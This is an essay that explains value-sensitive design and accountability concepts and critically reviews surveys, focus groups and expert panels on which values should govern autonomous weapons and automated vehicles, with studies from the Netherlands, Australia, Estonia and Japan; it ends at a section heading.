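# Asking stakeholders and experts which values should govern autonomous weapons and automated vehicles

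## Value hierarchies, accountability and ways of asking people

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once deployed, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving. Either machine can kill, and what it does when lives are at risk depends largely on choices that engineers, companies, regulators and commanders made months or years earlier. Many of those choices concern values, meaning things that a person or group considers important in life, such as safety or human dignity.

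Engineers can build a value like dignity into a system only if someone first translates it into design requirements. These are concrete, checkable properties that the system or its operating procedure must have, such as a maximum stopping distance or a log file that nobody can alter. The field of design for values studies how to make this translation. It goes back to work on human–computer interaction that Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1980s. As Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values*, it starts from the assumption that technology is value-laden, meaning that its social effects depend on how people designed it as well as on how they use it. Researchers in this and neighbouring fields have since asked soldiers, engineers, safety professionals and members of the public which values should govern weapons and vehicles. The value hierarchy is a tool for turning their answers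 into requirements that engineers can use.

### From a value to a number

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the value hierarchy in 2013. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule that requires or forbids something in order to respect a value in a given setting. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, uses user autonomy as an example. The norms include choosing the option that supports users' autonomy and not steering users' decisions. The design requirements include always showing users the available options, with the pros and cons of each.

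Moving down the hierarchy is called specification, and it takes two steps, from value to norm and from norm to requirement. Each step adds content that the layer above did not contain, so it is not a deduction, and reasonable people could choose differently. To move up, one asks of a requirement, "For the sake of what do we want this?" The answer should be a norm, and asking the same question about the norm should lead to a value. Moving up also works for an existing product whose makers never wrote down any values.

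Van de Poel's standard example is housing for laying hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from one of his lectures. The value is animal welfare, and the norms under it include enough living space and the presence of laying nests. The living-space norm then becomes two measurable requirements, at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. The 450 cm² is required for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of animal welfare.

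The Delft Design for Values Institute fairly criticises the usual three-layer picture for leaving out a step. Before specifying a value, somebody has to decide what it means, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Ethologists, for example, tend to define animal welfare as meeting the needs an animal has in natural circumstances. One could instead define it by how the animal feels, and use stress as the measure. Under the first definition, hens need nests if they make them in natural circumstances, while under the second, the case for nests depends on whether hens show more stress without them. The two definitions might lead to the same norms, but the evidence for those norms would differ, and so would the argument when someone challenges them.

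Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Delft dissertation written with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, takes from van de Poel's work two criteria for whether a norm specifies a value well. The norm should be an appropriate response to the value and a sufficient one. A requirement, in turn, should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve the aim. Van de Poel's *Design for values* (an undated lecture with the same title as the handbook chapter) raises the underlying question, under the heading of adequacy, of whether a design that meets the requirements counts as respecting the value.

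For the hens, the living-space norm is clearly the right kind of response to a concern for welfare. It is not sufficient alone, which is why the norm about nests stands next to it. The number is much harder to defend. Compassion in World Farming's *Enriched cages do not meet the welfare needs of laying hens* (2026) cites measurements according to which a hen takes up 670 cm² standing, 1,190 cm² dustbathing and 1,316 cm² turning around. If those are right, a cage could satisfy the 450 cm² requirement to the letter and give each hen less floor than she covers by standing still. (The source is a campaign group, and the studies it cites disagree with each other in places: one puts wing flapping at 2,841 cm², another at 1,693 cm².)

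European legislators did specify the value again, in a 1999 directive that prohibited conventional battery cages from 2012. According to an earlier report by Compassion in World Farming, the directive still allowed "enriched" cages with a nest, perches, litter and 600 cm² of usable space per hen, while systems without cages had to offer at least 1,111 cm². The group also objects to enriched cages, which have a total area of 750 cm² per hen. Everyone in this dispute can agree that animal welfare matters and that hens need enough room, but they disagree about one step near the bottom of the hierarchy. Drawing the hierarchy shows where they disagree but doesn't resolve the dispute.

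An audience member at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question is morally important but that his approach does not cover it. The same limit applies to autonomous weapons. A value hierarchy for such a weapon presupposes that it will be built, so a respondent who thinks nobody should build it has no obvious place to say so.

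### What accountability means

People debating autonomous weapons constantly bring up accountability, but they use the word for several different things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on European governance, Bovens (2007) defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens sets aside the looser use, in which "accountable" is a compliment meaning roughly fair and open.

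Under Bovens's definition, a press release is not accountability, because it gives nobody the chance to ask the actor questions. Neither is an explanation that the actor was free to withhold. The actor must also face possible consequences, even if none follow, because this separates being held to account from merely providing information. These consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Transparency is also not enough, because open files may give a forum the information it needs but do not ensure that any forum will look at them.

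Accountability is easy to confuse with forward-looking responsibility and with blame. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what has yet to happen. In the formula that Verdiesen takes from van de Poel, A is responsible for X to B when A owes it to B to see to it that X. Blame concerns the past, as accountability does, but has more conditions. A person is to blame only if they were capable of acting responsibly, were causally connected to the outcome, and did something wrong without justification or excuse.

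A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area near a village has a forward-looking responsibility to ensure that it does not strike civilians. If it does, the commander may be held accountable by having to explain the decision to a military court. The court may then find that the commander took every reasonable precaution, in which case the commander has been accountable but is not to blame. According to Verdiesen, much of the literature on "accountability gaps" in autonomous weapons is actually about gaps in blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also distinguishes separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If specialists mix up these meanings, survey respondents probably do too, and a high score for "accountability" may reflect a wish to have someone to punish.

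Verdiesen also gives a value hierarchy for accountability over an autonomous weapon, with two norms and six requirements:

| Norm | Design requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency of decision-making | Visualise the decision tree; show the decision variables, such as the expected collateral damage of different attacks; present the sensor information, such as images of the site |
| Insight into the algorithm | Provide a screen for viewing information; present the algorithm in human-readable form; allow a download of the changes that machine learning has made to it |

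Both norms are appropriate under Bovens's definition, but even together they are not sufficient. They give a forum material to examine but do not oblige anyone to explain anything. The dissertation mentions a forum only when it remarks that an independent party, such as a United Nations war tribunal, could study the downloaded changes. It also describes a technical gap, where nobody can retrieve the information; a socio-technical gap, where operators lack the skill or motivation to interpret it; and a governance gap, where no institution presses them to give an account. The six requirements mostly address the technical gap. Closing the governance gap would take requirements on procedures and institutions.

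Turning a value into something measurable takes value judgements, so nobody can claim to have measured the value objectively. Verdiesen's dissertation therefore uses the hierarchy for orientation and does not derive its requirements strictly from it.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats have often responded to worries about accountability by demanding "meaningful human control", a phrase that for years had no agreed meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity.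 An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails the condition even when its answers are right, because it would misclassify a husky standing in snow. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

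### Why designers have to ask

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, or which ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that designers must first identify the relevant people and their relevant reasons, and must decide how responsive the system has to be in each setting. They suggest that an automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. Which conventions it should follow depends at least partly on what road users expect of each other, which an engineer at a desk does not know.

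Designers also don't reliably know which values are at stake. Van de Poel notes that their own values will shape the product anyway, but those values come with biases and blind spots, and a design affects many people besides its designers. The design-for-values literature separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect ones, whom it affects even though they don't use it, such as pedestrians near an automated car. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, is an example of a missed value. Bystanders found it intrusive even when it was not recording, so a design team that considered only data privacy would have missed the problem.

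Even when a list contains the right values, their meaning depends on the setting. Verdiesen contrasts a military drone over empty country with the 300 drones that flew in formation at the 2017 Super Bowl. Safety is a value in both cases, but above a crowd it may call for stricter distance norms, which may in turn require different rotors and proximity software. Van de Poel makes a similar point about a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while, but if it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and a database that records their decisions.

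Values also need to be ranked when they conflict. A lighter car uses less energy, but a lower weight makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. Engineers can work out the trade-off between energy use and safety, but they can't tell from engineering knowledge which of the two people would rather keep.

Asking people will often reveal disagreement, and the value hierarchy helps to locate it. Van de Poel lists four things that stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant to the design task, how important it is compared with others, what the best conception of it is, and how to specify it in the particular case. The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. People who rank safety differently need to discuss trade-offs, but better data may be enough to settle a dispute over following distance between people who agree on safety.

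A serious objection from within the field is that what people consider important is not always morally valuable. Some people may find it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that does not make discrimination a value to design for. Van de Poel concludes that designers cannot simply accept stakeholders' values and should ask what reasons support them, preferably through collective deliberation, so that designers do not just overrule everyone else. Stakeholders may also overlook a value that matters. A survey result is therefore evidence about which values belong in the top layer of a hierarchy, but someone still has to use that evidence to argue for including them.

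Consulting people does not create accountability either. Bovens classes consultation and participation as inputs before a decision, without the justification, judgement and consequences that accountability involves. A defence ministry could survey thousands of citizens about a weapon without having to answer to any of them for what it then does.

### What each way of asking produces

Friedman and a co-author list 17 methods for bringing values into design, and Van de Poel adds others, including text mining. Five formats matter most here for eliciting values, which means getting people to state their values, reasons or preferences in a structured way. The formats yield different kinds of material, and none covers every level of the value hierarchy.

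In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and get numerical results: average ratings, rankings, differences between groups, or differences between two versions of a scenario. Of the five methods, surveys are the best for finding out how widely people hold a value and how they rank it against others, so they are mainly useful for the top layer. However, researchers need a list of values to write the questionnaire, and a value missing from that list can appear in the results only if the survey includes an open question. A survey can also cover norms if it includes questions about particular rules ("should a person approve every strike?"), but few respondents will explain how they interpreted the question.

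In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares topics but can follow up on the answers, and afterwards sorts the transcripts into themes. Interviewees can bring up values that nobody had listed, and when they explain what they would do in a concrete situation and why, they often state something close to a norm. However, the samples are small, so researchers cannot infer from them how common a view is. The sorting also depends on the researcher, who may label a comment about blame as "accountability".

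In both interviews and surveys, the values people name depend partly on the wording of the prompt. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study in which people used ethical theories to think about a technology, concluded that different theories encourage different perspectives on it and recommends drawing on several.

The Delphi method questions a panel of experts over several rounds. The experts stay anonymous to one another, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior figure from swaying the rest. What comes out is a set of statements with a level of agreement attached to each, often with the reasons of those who still dissent. This suits the middle layer, since experts can propose a norm in one round and sharpen it in the next, and a panel with enough technical knowledge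 can get as far as requirements. But panellists may move towards the group's answer because it is the group's answer, and the vaguer a statement is, the easier it is to agree on. (Value deliberation, in which participants rank options, discuss the values at stake and rank again, also asks people twice, but puts the values themselves at the centre of the discussion.)

In a workshop, participants work together on a task, such as mapping who is affected, acting out a scenario or sketching an interface. Researchers collect drawings, proposed features and a record of the arguments. Because participants work on something concrete, a workshop can reach the bottom layer of the value hierarchy more easily than an interview can. Researchers can then sort the proposals into value flows, which are features that most stakeholders want and designers should usually include, and value dams, which are features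 that some stakeholders strongly oppose and designers should avoid. Participants may also agree on a requirement while disagreeing about the value behind it, which is often good enough for design. But Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. In a workshop on weapons, for example, a conscript is unlikely to speak as freely as a colonel.

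A budgeted choice task gives each participant a set of priced options and a budget that cannot cover them all. Participatory value evaluation is a version that also asks people to explain their choices. The budget prevents participants from treating everything as very important, as they can on a rating scale, so their choices show what they will give up. The options are usually concrete measures, close to design requirements, and participants explain in writing why they chose them. The task therefore starts near the bottom of the hierarchy and collects material for the layers above. Its weakness is that the researchers choose the options and set the prices. A participant who cares about something that no option serves can say so only in the explanation.

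## Surveys of military personnel in the Netherlands, Australia and Estonia

Researchers in the Netherlands, Australia and Estonia were among the first to ask people in or around the armed forces what they think of autonomous weapons. They studied attitudes: how much people trust such weapons, worry about them or would serve beside them. The studies are useful for filling a value hierarchy, though they weren't designed for that, mainly because the Dutch researchers produced a list of nine values that two later Dutch expert panels reused.

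### Where the nine Dutch values came from

The list originated in a master's thesis, Verdiesen (2017), *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with support from the Royal Netherlands Army. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) published the survey results, together with those of a second, civilian sample, in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

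Verdiesen began with two general lists: 16 human values that Cheng and Fleischmann had compiled from earlier inventories, and four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, justice, doing good and not doing harm). Verdiesen added five values from the literature on autonomous weapons: human dignity, harm, security, responsibility and accountability. Fifty-seven people then completed an exploratory online survey. Of the four medical principles, they thought not doing harm applied most to autonomous weapons and autonomy least. From the 16 human values, they most often picked security, intelligence, responsibility, justice and social order. When they were asked to add a value missing from the lists, most answers were accountability or effectiveness.

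Six experts were then interviewed: an AI researcher, two campaigners, a political scientist and two Dutch officers. They had each chosen three photographs beforehand and explained in the interview what value each photograph represented. Verdiesen and a fellow student sorted the transcripts separately and kept the 22 items on which they agreed, including accountability, responsibility and human dignity.

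Several of the 22 are norms rather than values. "Intervene at all times" and "recall them" are rules about how people must be able to handle the weapon, and an engineer could turn the second into a requirement for a data link and a return command. No autonomous weapon as the thesis defines it could satisfy these two norms, because under its definition, taken from a Dutch advisory council, nobody can stop an attack after launch. The interviews had therefore produced material for the middle layer of a hierarchy, but none of it reached the final questionnaire.

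That questionnaire covered blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. According to Verdiesen and colleagues, these were the values that appeared most often in the literature and that respondents considered most important. The thesis does not support this, since its combined overview of the survey and interview results contains only three of the nine: harm, human dignity and fairness. The nine also do not include accountability and responsibility, which came up in both the survey and the interviews.

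Verdiesen acknowledges that the three researchers involved discussed the selection at length but had no objective method for it, and that other researchers would probably have chosen differently. The three kept harm, for example, but not control. The project's main topic also changed to whether people see autonomous weapons as agents, because this interested the MIT group that hosted it, and the researchers measured the values alongside it. This probably explains why the list looks odd as a list of values. Support and expectations are attitudes, and Verdiesen and colleagues concede that anxiety is an emotion.

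### One convoy, three drones

In the main experiment, every respondent read about a military convoy near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone flying overhead. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

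Each respondent saw one of three versions of the story, randomly assigned. The drone was "human operated" in one version and "autonomous" in another. In the third, it was autonomous and also weighed the pros and cons of several options before deciding to attack. The events and the deaths were the same in all three, so any difference in the answers should come from the description of the drone.

The first sample came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on. Of the 327 responses, 239 were usable, 149 from soldiers and 90 from civilian staff. All but 12 of the 239 were men. The second sample was 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people, mostly in the United States, do small tasks for pay. Everyone rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). In the table, the first number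 is the average for the human-operated drone and the other two are for the autonomous versions.

| Value | Statement, in short | Dutch defence staff | Online civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | The drone is to blame | 23; 15 and 18 | 29; 49 and 50 |
| Trust | It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41; 30 and 30 | 43; 40 and 42 |
| Harm | Its actions caused harm | No difference | No difference |
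| Human dignity | Its actions respect human dignity | 36; 28 and 24 | 29; 31 and 31 |
| Confidence | I am confident it will act correctly in future | Higher if human-operated | No difference |
| Expectations | Its actions match my expectations | No difference | No difference |
| Support | I support the military using such drones | Higher if human-operated | Higher if human-operated |
| Fairness | Its actions are fair | No difference | No difference |
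| Anxiety | Its actions worry me | 53; 67 and 72 | 58; 66 and 70 |

Defence staff saw less respect for human dignity when no human operated the drone, even though nine people die in every version of the scenario. Verdiesen contrasts this with the philosopher Asa Kasher's view that dignity depends on the intentions of the person using a weapon, not on the kind of weapon. Even the human-operated drone scored only 36, so these respondents generally saw little respect for dignity in that strike.

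Soldiers and civilians both felt more anxiety about autonomous drones and supported them less. Verdiesen and colleagues also present human dignity as common ground between the two groups, but this is wrong because the civilians gave all three drones practically the same dignity score.

A more basic limitation is that none of the nine statements measures how important a value is. Respondents judged one drone's conduct in terms of values such as dignity and fairness, so someone who cares a lot about human dignity and someone who barely thinks about it could both answer 25. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the values, but they do show which of the nine were scored differently depending on whether a human operated the weapon.

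The comparison among defence staff also has a technical weakness. The software should have divided respondents evenly among the three versions, but 64 completed the human-operated one and 96 the plain autonomous one. The software may have failed, or people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have given up when they got a story about a human-operated drone. In the second case, the groups may have differed from the start.

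### Soldiers did not see a mere tool

Verdiesen had expected soldiers to treat an autonomous weapon like any other weapon, as a tool for achieving an effect. The formal hypothesis was that they would not attribute mental states to it. If so, they should rate the plain autonomous drone no higher on agency than the human-operated one, and clearly lower than the drone that weighs its options. The agency score was the average rating of four statements, such as that the drone thinks independently about what to do about the vehicle.

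Neither prediction held. Defence staff saw significantly more agency in the plain autonomous drone than in the human-operated one (p = 0.001). Adding the sentence about weighing options to the autonomous version made little further difference, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Verdiesen rejected the hypothesis and concluded that people see these weapons as more than a tool.

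This goes somewhat further than the questions support. All four statements describe the drone as thinking or deciding "independently", which is roughly what "autonomous" means. Respondents who regard the drone as a flying computer program could agree with them because they had just read that it was autonomous. Soldiers also saw much more agency than their civilian colleagues did in the drone that weighs its options, and one explanation Verdiesen considers is that soldiers took the description more literally. Some respondents rejected the idea of an autonomous drone. One wrote that a drone is "a tool that can never operate autonomously". The finding is still useful because it shows that the word "autonomous" was enough to make defence staff describe a drone as deciding for itself, whether or not they thought it had a mind.

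### Why blame cannot stand in for accountability

Blame is the closest of the nine values to accountability, but it is a poor substitute. The survey measured it with the statement "The drone is to blame for the action." In Bovens's terms, this makes the drone the actor and leaves out the forum. It also covers the verdict but not whether anyone should have to give an explanation first. A drone can't justify itself to a military court, so a rating of its blame does not show who should answer to whom.

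Defence staff gave the human-operated drone higher blame scores than the autonomous ones, while civilians did the reverse. This may be because the story never mentions an operator as a person. Verdiesen only replaced the word "autonomous" with "human operated", so respondents who wanted to blame the operator could do so only by blaming the drone, and defence staff may have done this more than civilians. A low score for an autonomous drone is also ambiguous, since respondents may have thought that nobody was at fault, or that the commander or the programmers were.

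Two earlier pilot studies by Verdiesen on Mechanical Turk, with 510 and 709 usable responses, had addressed the question more directly by including the statement that the commander is to blame. In the first, people who saw more agency in the drone tended to blame the drone more (a correlation of 0.18) and the commander less (−0.24). In the second, participants blamed the commander much less for a bad outcome if they had read that the weapon could learn from its mistakes or was sometimes unpredictable.

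The correlations are weak, but the pattern should worry anyone who wants commanders to remain accountable. A commander who sends out a weapon known to be unpredictable has more to explain. If the public thinks such a commander has less to explain, describing a weapon as "autonomous" or "learning" may itself reduce the pressure on the people who deploy it. The final study left out the questions about the commander because Verdiesen was unsure what explained the results and had no time for more pilot studies. Those questions also measured only blame, so respondents could not say that a blameless commander must still explain the strike.

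The thesis does contain the accountability hierarchy described earlier, but only as an example in the literature review to guide the survey work. Its norms and requirements are therefore the researcher's own. For the design phase, Verdiesen proposed collecting opinions through a version of the Moral Machine for autonomous weapons. The original is an MIT website where millions of people have judged dilemmas involving automated cars. Visitors to the new version would compare pairs of strikes that differ in a single respect, such as the type of drone or the number of bystanders. Verdiesen and colleagues likewise left building a hierarchy to later research.

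### Australian officer cadets

Accountability does appear by name in a larger survey from Australia. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Almost all were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. About 45% belonged to the army, 33% to the air force and 22% to the navy. They had little or no command experience but may one day lead units that include such weapons.

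The cadets first said whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots, in four scenarios where the robots had increasing autonomy. When a human operator controlled every function, only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6% when the robot performed some pre-programmed functions by itself under human control. In the third scenario, the robot could use force in predefined areas based on pre-programmed decisions, and the share who were at least somewhat willing fell to 51.7%. The robot in the fourth scenario met the common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

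Galliott and Wyatt report that a "significant majority" would not deploy alongside this last robot, but their figures for the separate services don't quite support that. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall. The claim can be true only if it also counts cadets who were unsure, as the article does in a note on the army's answers to the third scenario. Still, a far larger share were unwilling to deploy with this robot than with the first two, which contradicts the common assumption that young officers are naturally keen on autonomous weapons.

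The cadets then rated 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks by how important each was to their willingness to deploy alongside such systems. More than 86% called the accuracy of targeting and identification important, while 83% said the same of safety, 75.5% of loss of human control, and 59.4% of accountability issues.

Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets worry more about a robot going rogue than about accountability, which officers have to think about anyway, and they recommend further research into the reasons. However, hardly any cadets dismissed accountability; they just put it in the top category less often than loss of control. Another 13% rated loss of control as somewhat important, and 29.1% rated accountability that way, which brings the total to 88.5% for each.

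It is also hard to know how the cadets understood "accountability issues". The phrase could mean that nobody answers for an unlawful killing. To a future platoon commander, it could equally mean having to answer personally for something a robot did. The first worry calls for a rule that someone must always be answerable, and the second calls for a limit on what a commander has to answer for. Some cadets may also have thought control mattered more because keeping humans in control would make it clear enough who is accountable.

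Most cadets rated all 13 risks as at least somewhat important, but critics argue that scales without trade-offs inflate the ratings of every value. The clearest exception to these high ratings was among the benefits. Fewer than 12% called it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to enemy combatants, compared with 83% to 89% for harm to Australian forces, allied forces and civilians.

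Galliott and Wyatt treat this as a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. It is also a warning for value hierarchies. Autonomous weapons are meant to kill enemy combatants, and the objection from human dignity is largely about them. If designers took their values only from soldiers who might use the weapon, they could easily rank safety and accuracy highest and include no norm about how the weapon treats its targets.

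Surveys of soldiers remain rare. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) also draw on a survey of cadets at the academy, but they still describe the evidence on how algorithmic warfare affects military personnel as limited.

### Estonian focus groups and interviews

The Estonian researchers asked about responsibility most directly, though at first they surveyed civilians. They were part of a European Union project on unmanned ground vehicles, whose team included Eleri Lillemäe, the Estonian officer Janar Pekarev and Camilla Guldahl Cooper, a Norwegian specialist in military law. According to Estonian World's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, Estonian-led study shows*, they surveyed civilians because governments usually buy weapons with public money, so the public should have a say, but governments seldom ask them. Team members differed on how well the law could cope. According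 to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022), Cooper concluded that armed forces can use unmanned systems lawfully if they take great care. Pekarev expected some violations even from weapons able to follow the law of armed conflict, and asked who would then be legally responsible.

*Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2023) describes six online focus groups, four in Estonian and two in Russian, held with 53 residents of Estonia in spring 2021. In sessions of about two hours, participants watched a short video of an armed robotic vehicle moving through a forest and engaging a target, then discussed a series of questions. One was who should be responsible for the consequences of an autonomous machine's decisions, including decisions about life and death.

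Pekarev counted how often the participants mentioned each candidate:

| Who should be responsible | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Commander | 9 |
| Chief of defence | 7 |
| The state | 5 |
| Operator | 3 |
| Software engineer | 3 |
| Head of state | 2 |

Pekarev reports a consensus that a commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon should be held responsible for any unlawful killings. Nine mentions out of 29 is weak evidence of a consensus. Participants did mostly assign responsibility to people who give orders or to the state, and seldom to the operator or the engineers. One argued that responsibility lies with the superior who gave the order, whether to a soldier or to a machine.

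These answers are closer to norms than the Dutch or Australian results. "The commander who ordered the mission is responsible for unlawful killings" specifies who must answer and for what. Participants also tended to agree with another norm, that machines may support decisions but should not make decisions about life and death. The accountability relationship is still incomplete, because nobody asked to whom the commander should answer. A designer would need to know this, since a parliamentary committee and a military court would need different records.

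In the discussions, participants were asked whether they would prefer machines or soldiers to defend their country in a war. They chose machines 22 times, mostly to spare lives, and soldiers nine times. One participant who preferred soldiers wanted to know "who is responsible for my life". In this small group, more people gave priority to their own soldiers' lives than to having a human who could be held responsible.

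Many participants had no firm view on whether it is ethical to develop autonomous weapons. Seven answers were yes, seven were no, 13 were both, and 26 gave no position. One participant recommended asking experts instead of "people from the street".

*Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (Pekarev, 2023) draws on in-depth interviews with 18 soldiers. Pekarev's doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (2024), combines the interviews with focus groups. One of its research questions is whom each group would hold responsible for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon.

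All of this material dates from 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev notes that by 2024 people had come to see AI-powered drones as an integral part of conventional war. Estonia borders Russia, so Estonian answers about using machines to defend the country may well have changed.

### Why a Japanese survey found more support

A survey in Japan seems to contradict the Dutch results. Partly because of the Dutch study, Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected most people to choose not to use an autonomous weapon. Of the 445 civilians whose answers they kept, 48.8% would use it, 24% would not, and 27.2% found it difficult to decide. They concluded that public opinion, previously negative, had become rather positive.

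The respondents had read a very different story from the Dutch one. They imagined being a decision-maker in Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties among A's combatants, 100 among B's combatants and 100 among B's civilians. Sending the autonomous weapon would cause none in Country A and 100 in total in Country B, which cuts casualties by more than half. In the Dutch story, the drone has just killed five children, and a human-operated drone would have killed them too.

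Other evidence suggests that this difference in wording matters a lot. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whom Verdiesen interviewed, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% if the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. In the first Dutch pilot, support depended strongly on whether bystanders died, but whether the drone was human-operated or autonomous made only a small difference, which was not significant. The Dutch civilians' story and the Japanese one might therefore have produced quite similar answers if the casualties had been the same.

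The two studies also differ in the alternative they gave respondents, which was a drone with a human operator in the Dutch study and a bloody infantry battle in the Japanese one. Arai and Matsumoto also asked about a remote-controlled weapon in place of the autonomous one, and 57.1% would use it. So when the comparison is closer to the Dutch one, more respondents favour the human-controlled weapon in Japan as well. The researchers call the difference not significant, which is a little surprising for a gap of eight percentage points among 445 people who answered both questions.

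The studies also asked for different kinds of answers. Japanese respondents had to choose a course of action before the battle, knowing the consequences of each option, while Dutch respondents rated a strike after it had gone wrong. The same person could consistently choose the autonomous weapon in the first case because it saves lives and report a great deal of worry in the second. Arai and Matsumoto make the related criticism that, because civilians die in every version of the Dutch scenario, the study can't show how people respond to the hope that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths. They also consider the 101-point scale too fine for opinions of this kind.

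The researchers' scenario did not work entirely as intended. Soldiers would cause 100 civilian casualties in Country B, while the autonomous weapon would cause at most 100 casualties there, so using the weapon could not increase civilian casualties. Yet 37.1% of respondents said that it would. They must have either misread the numbers or not believed them. Of these respondents, 41% would use the weapon, compared with 78% of those who thought it would reduce civilian casualties. Respondents' beliefs about the consequences seem to have mattered more than what the scenario stipulated.

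Differences in country, year and profession may also have affected the answers, but comparing these studies cannot separate their effects from that of the wording. The claim that opinion has become more positive over time is therefore weak. Testing it would require putting the same scenario to similar people in different years.

Even in Japan, the objections were familiar. The 107 people who would not use the weapon chose a reason from a short list. Of these, 51 chose that killing by machines violates human dignity, and 31 that machines cannot be held responsible for misfires or accidental shootings. The 217 who would use it chose from a list of reasons in favour, so they were not asked who should be held responsible for casualties.

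## Two Dutch expert panels on a weapon that protects soldiers

Most of the soldiers and civilians in these surveys answered alone and never had to defend their ratings to someone who disagreed. In November 2021, two online panels of experts on autonomous weapons had to explain their views to each other. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, asked them which values matter when such a weapon protects soldiers, and studied whether discussing those values changes what people find acceptable. The panels produced a useful list of values and some revealing disagreements, but the evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind is much weaker.

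### The scenario and its six options

In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices while an autonomous weapon flies overhead to protect them. It carries surveillance equipment, air-to-ground missiles, and software for recognising faces, people, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants compared five things the weapon could do next and a sixth option that rejects all five.

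| Option | What the weapon identifies | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers, using image recognition | Warns the soldiers of the movement and does nothing more |
| B | Same as A | Asks permission to attack |
| C | Same as A | Attacks automatically |
| D | All three people behind the rock as members of an opposing group aiming weapons at the soldiers, using facial recognition, with 99% confidence | Attacks automatically |
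| E | Same as D | Shares the identification with the commander and asks permission to attack |
| F | – | None of the options is acceptable |

The options differ in who decides to attack and in how much the weapon can tell about the people behind the rock. The machine behaves like an autonomous weapon in the usual sense only in C and D. In B and E a person has to approve the attack, and in A the machine only keeps watch from the air. In E the commander decides, but B doesn't specify who gives permission, so a panellist who cared about accountability would have had to guess who would answer for a strike.

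This story presents the weapon much more favorably than the one in the earlier Dutch survey, where a drone had just killed five children. It mentions no bystanders, the people behind the rock are aiming at soldiers, and nobody has died yet. That makes it a good test of what experts want a weapon to do before anyone knows the outcome, but a weaker test of how they would weigh harm to civilians, because no civilians appear in it. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that the setting affects both what the values mean to people and how much weight people give them.

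### Value deliberation in eight steps

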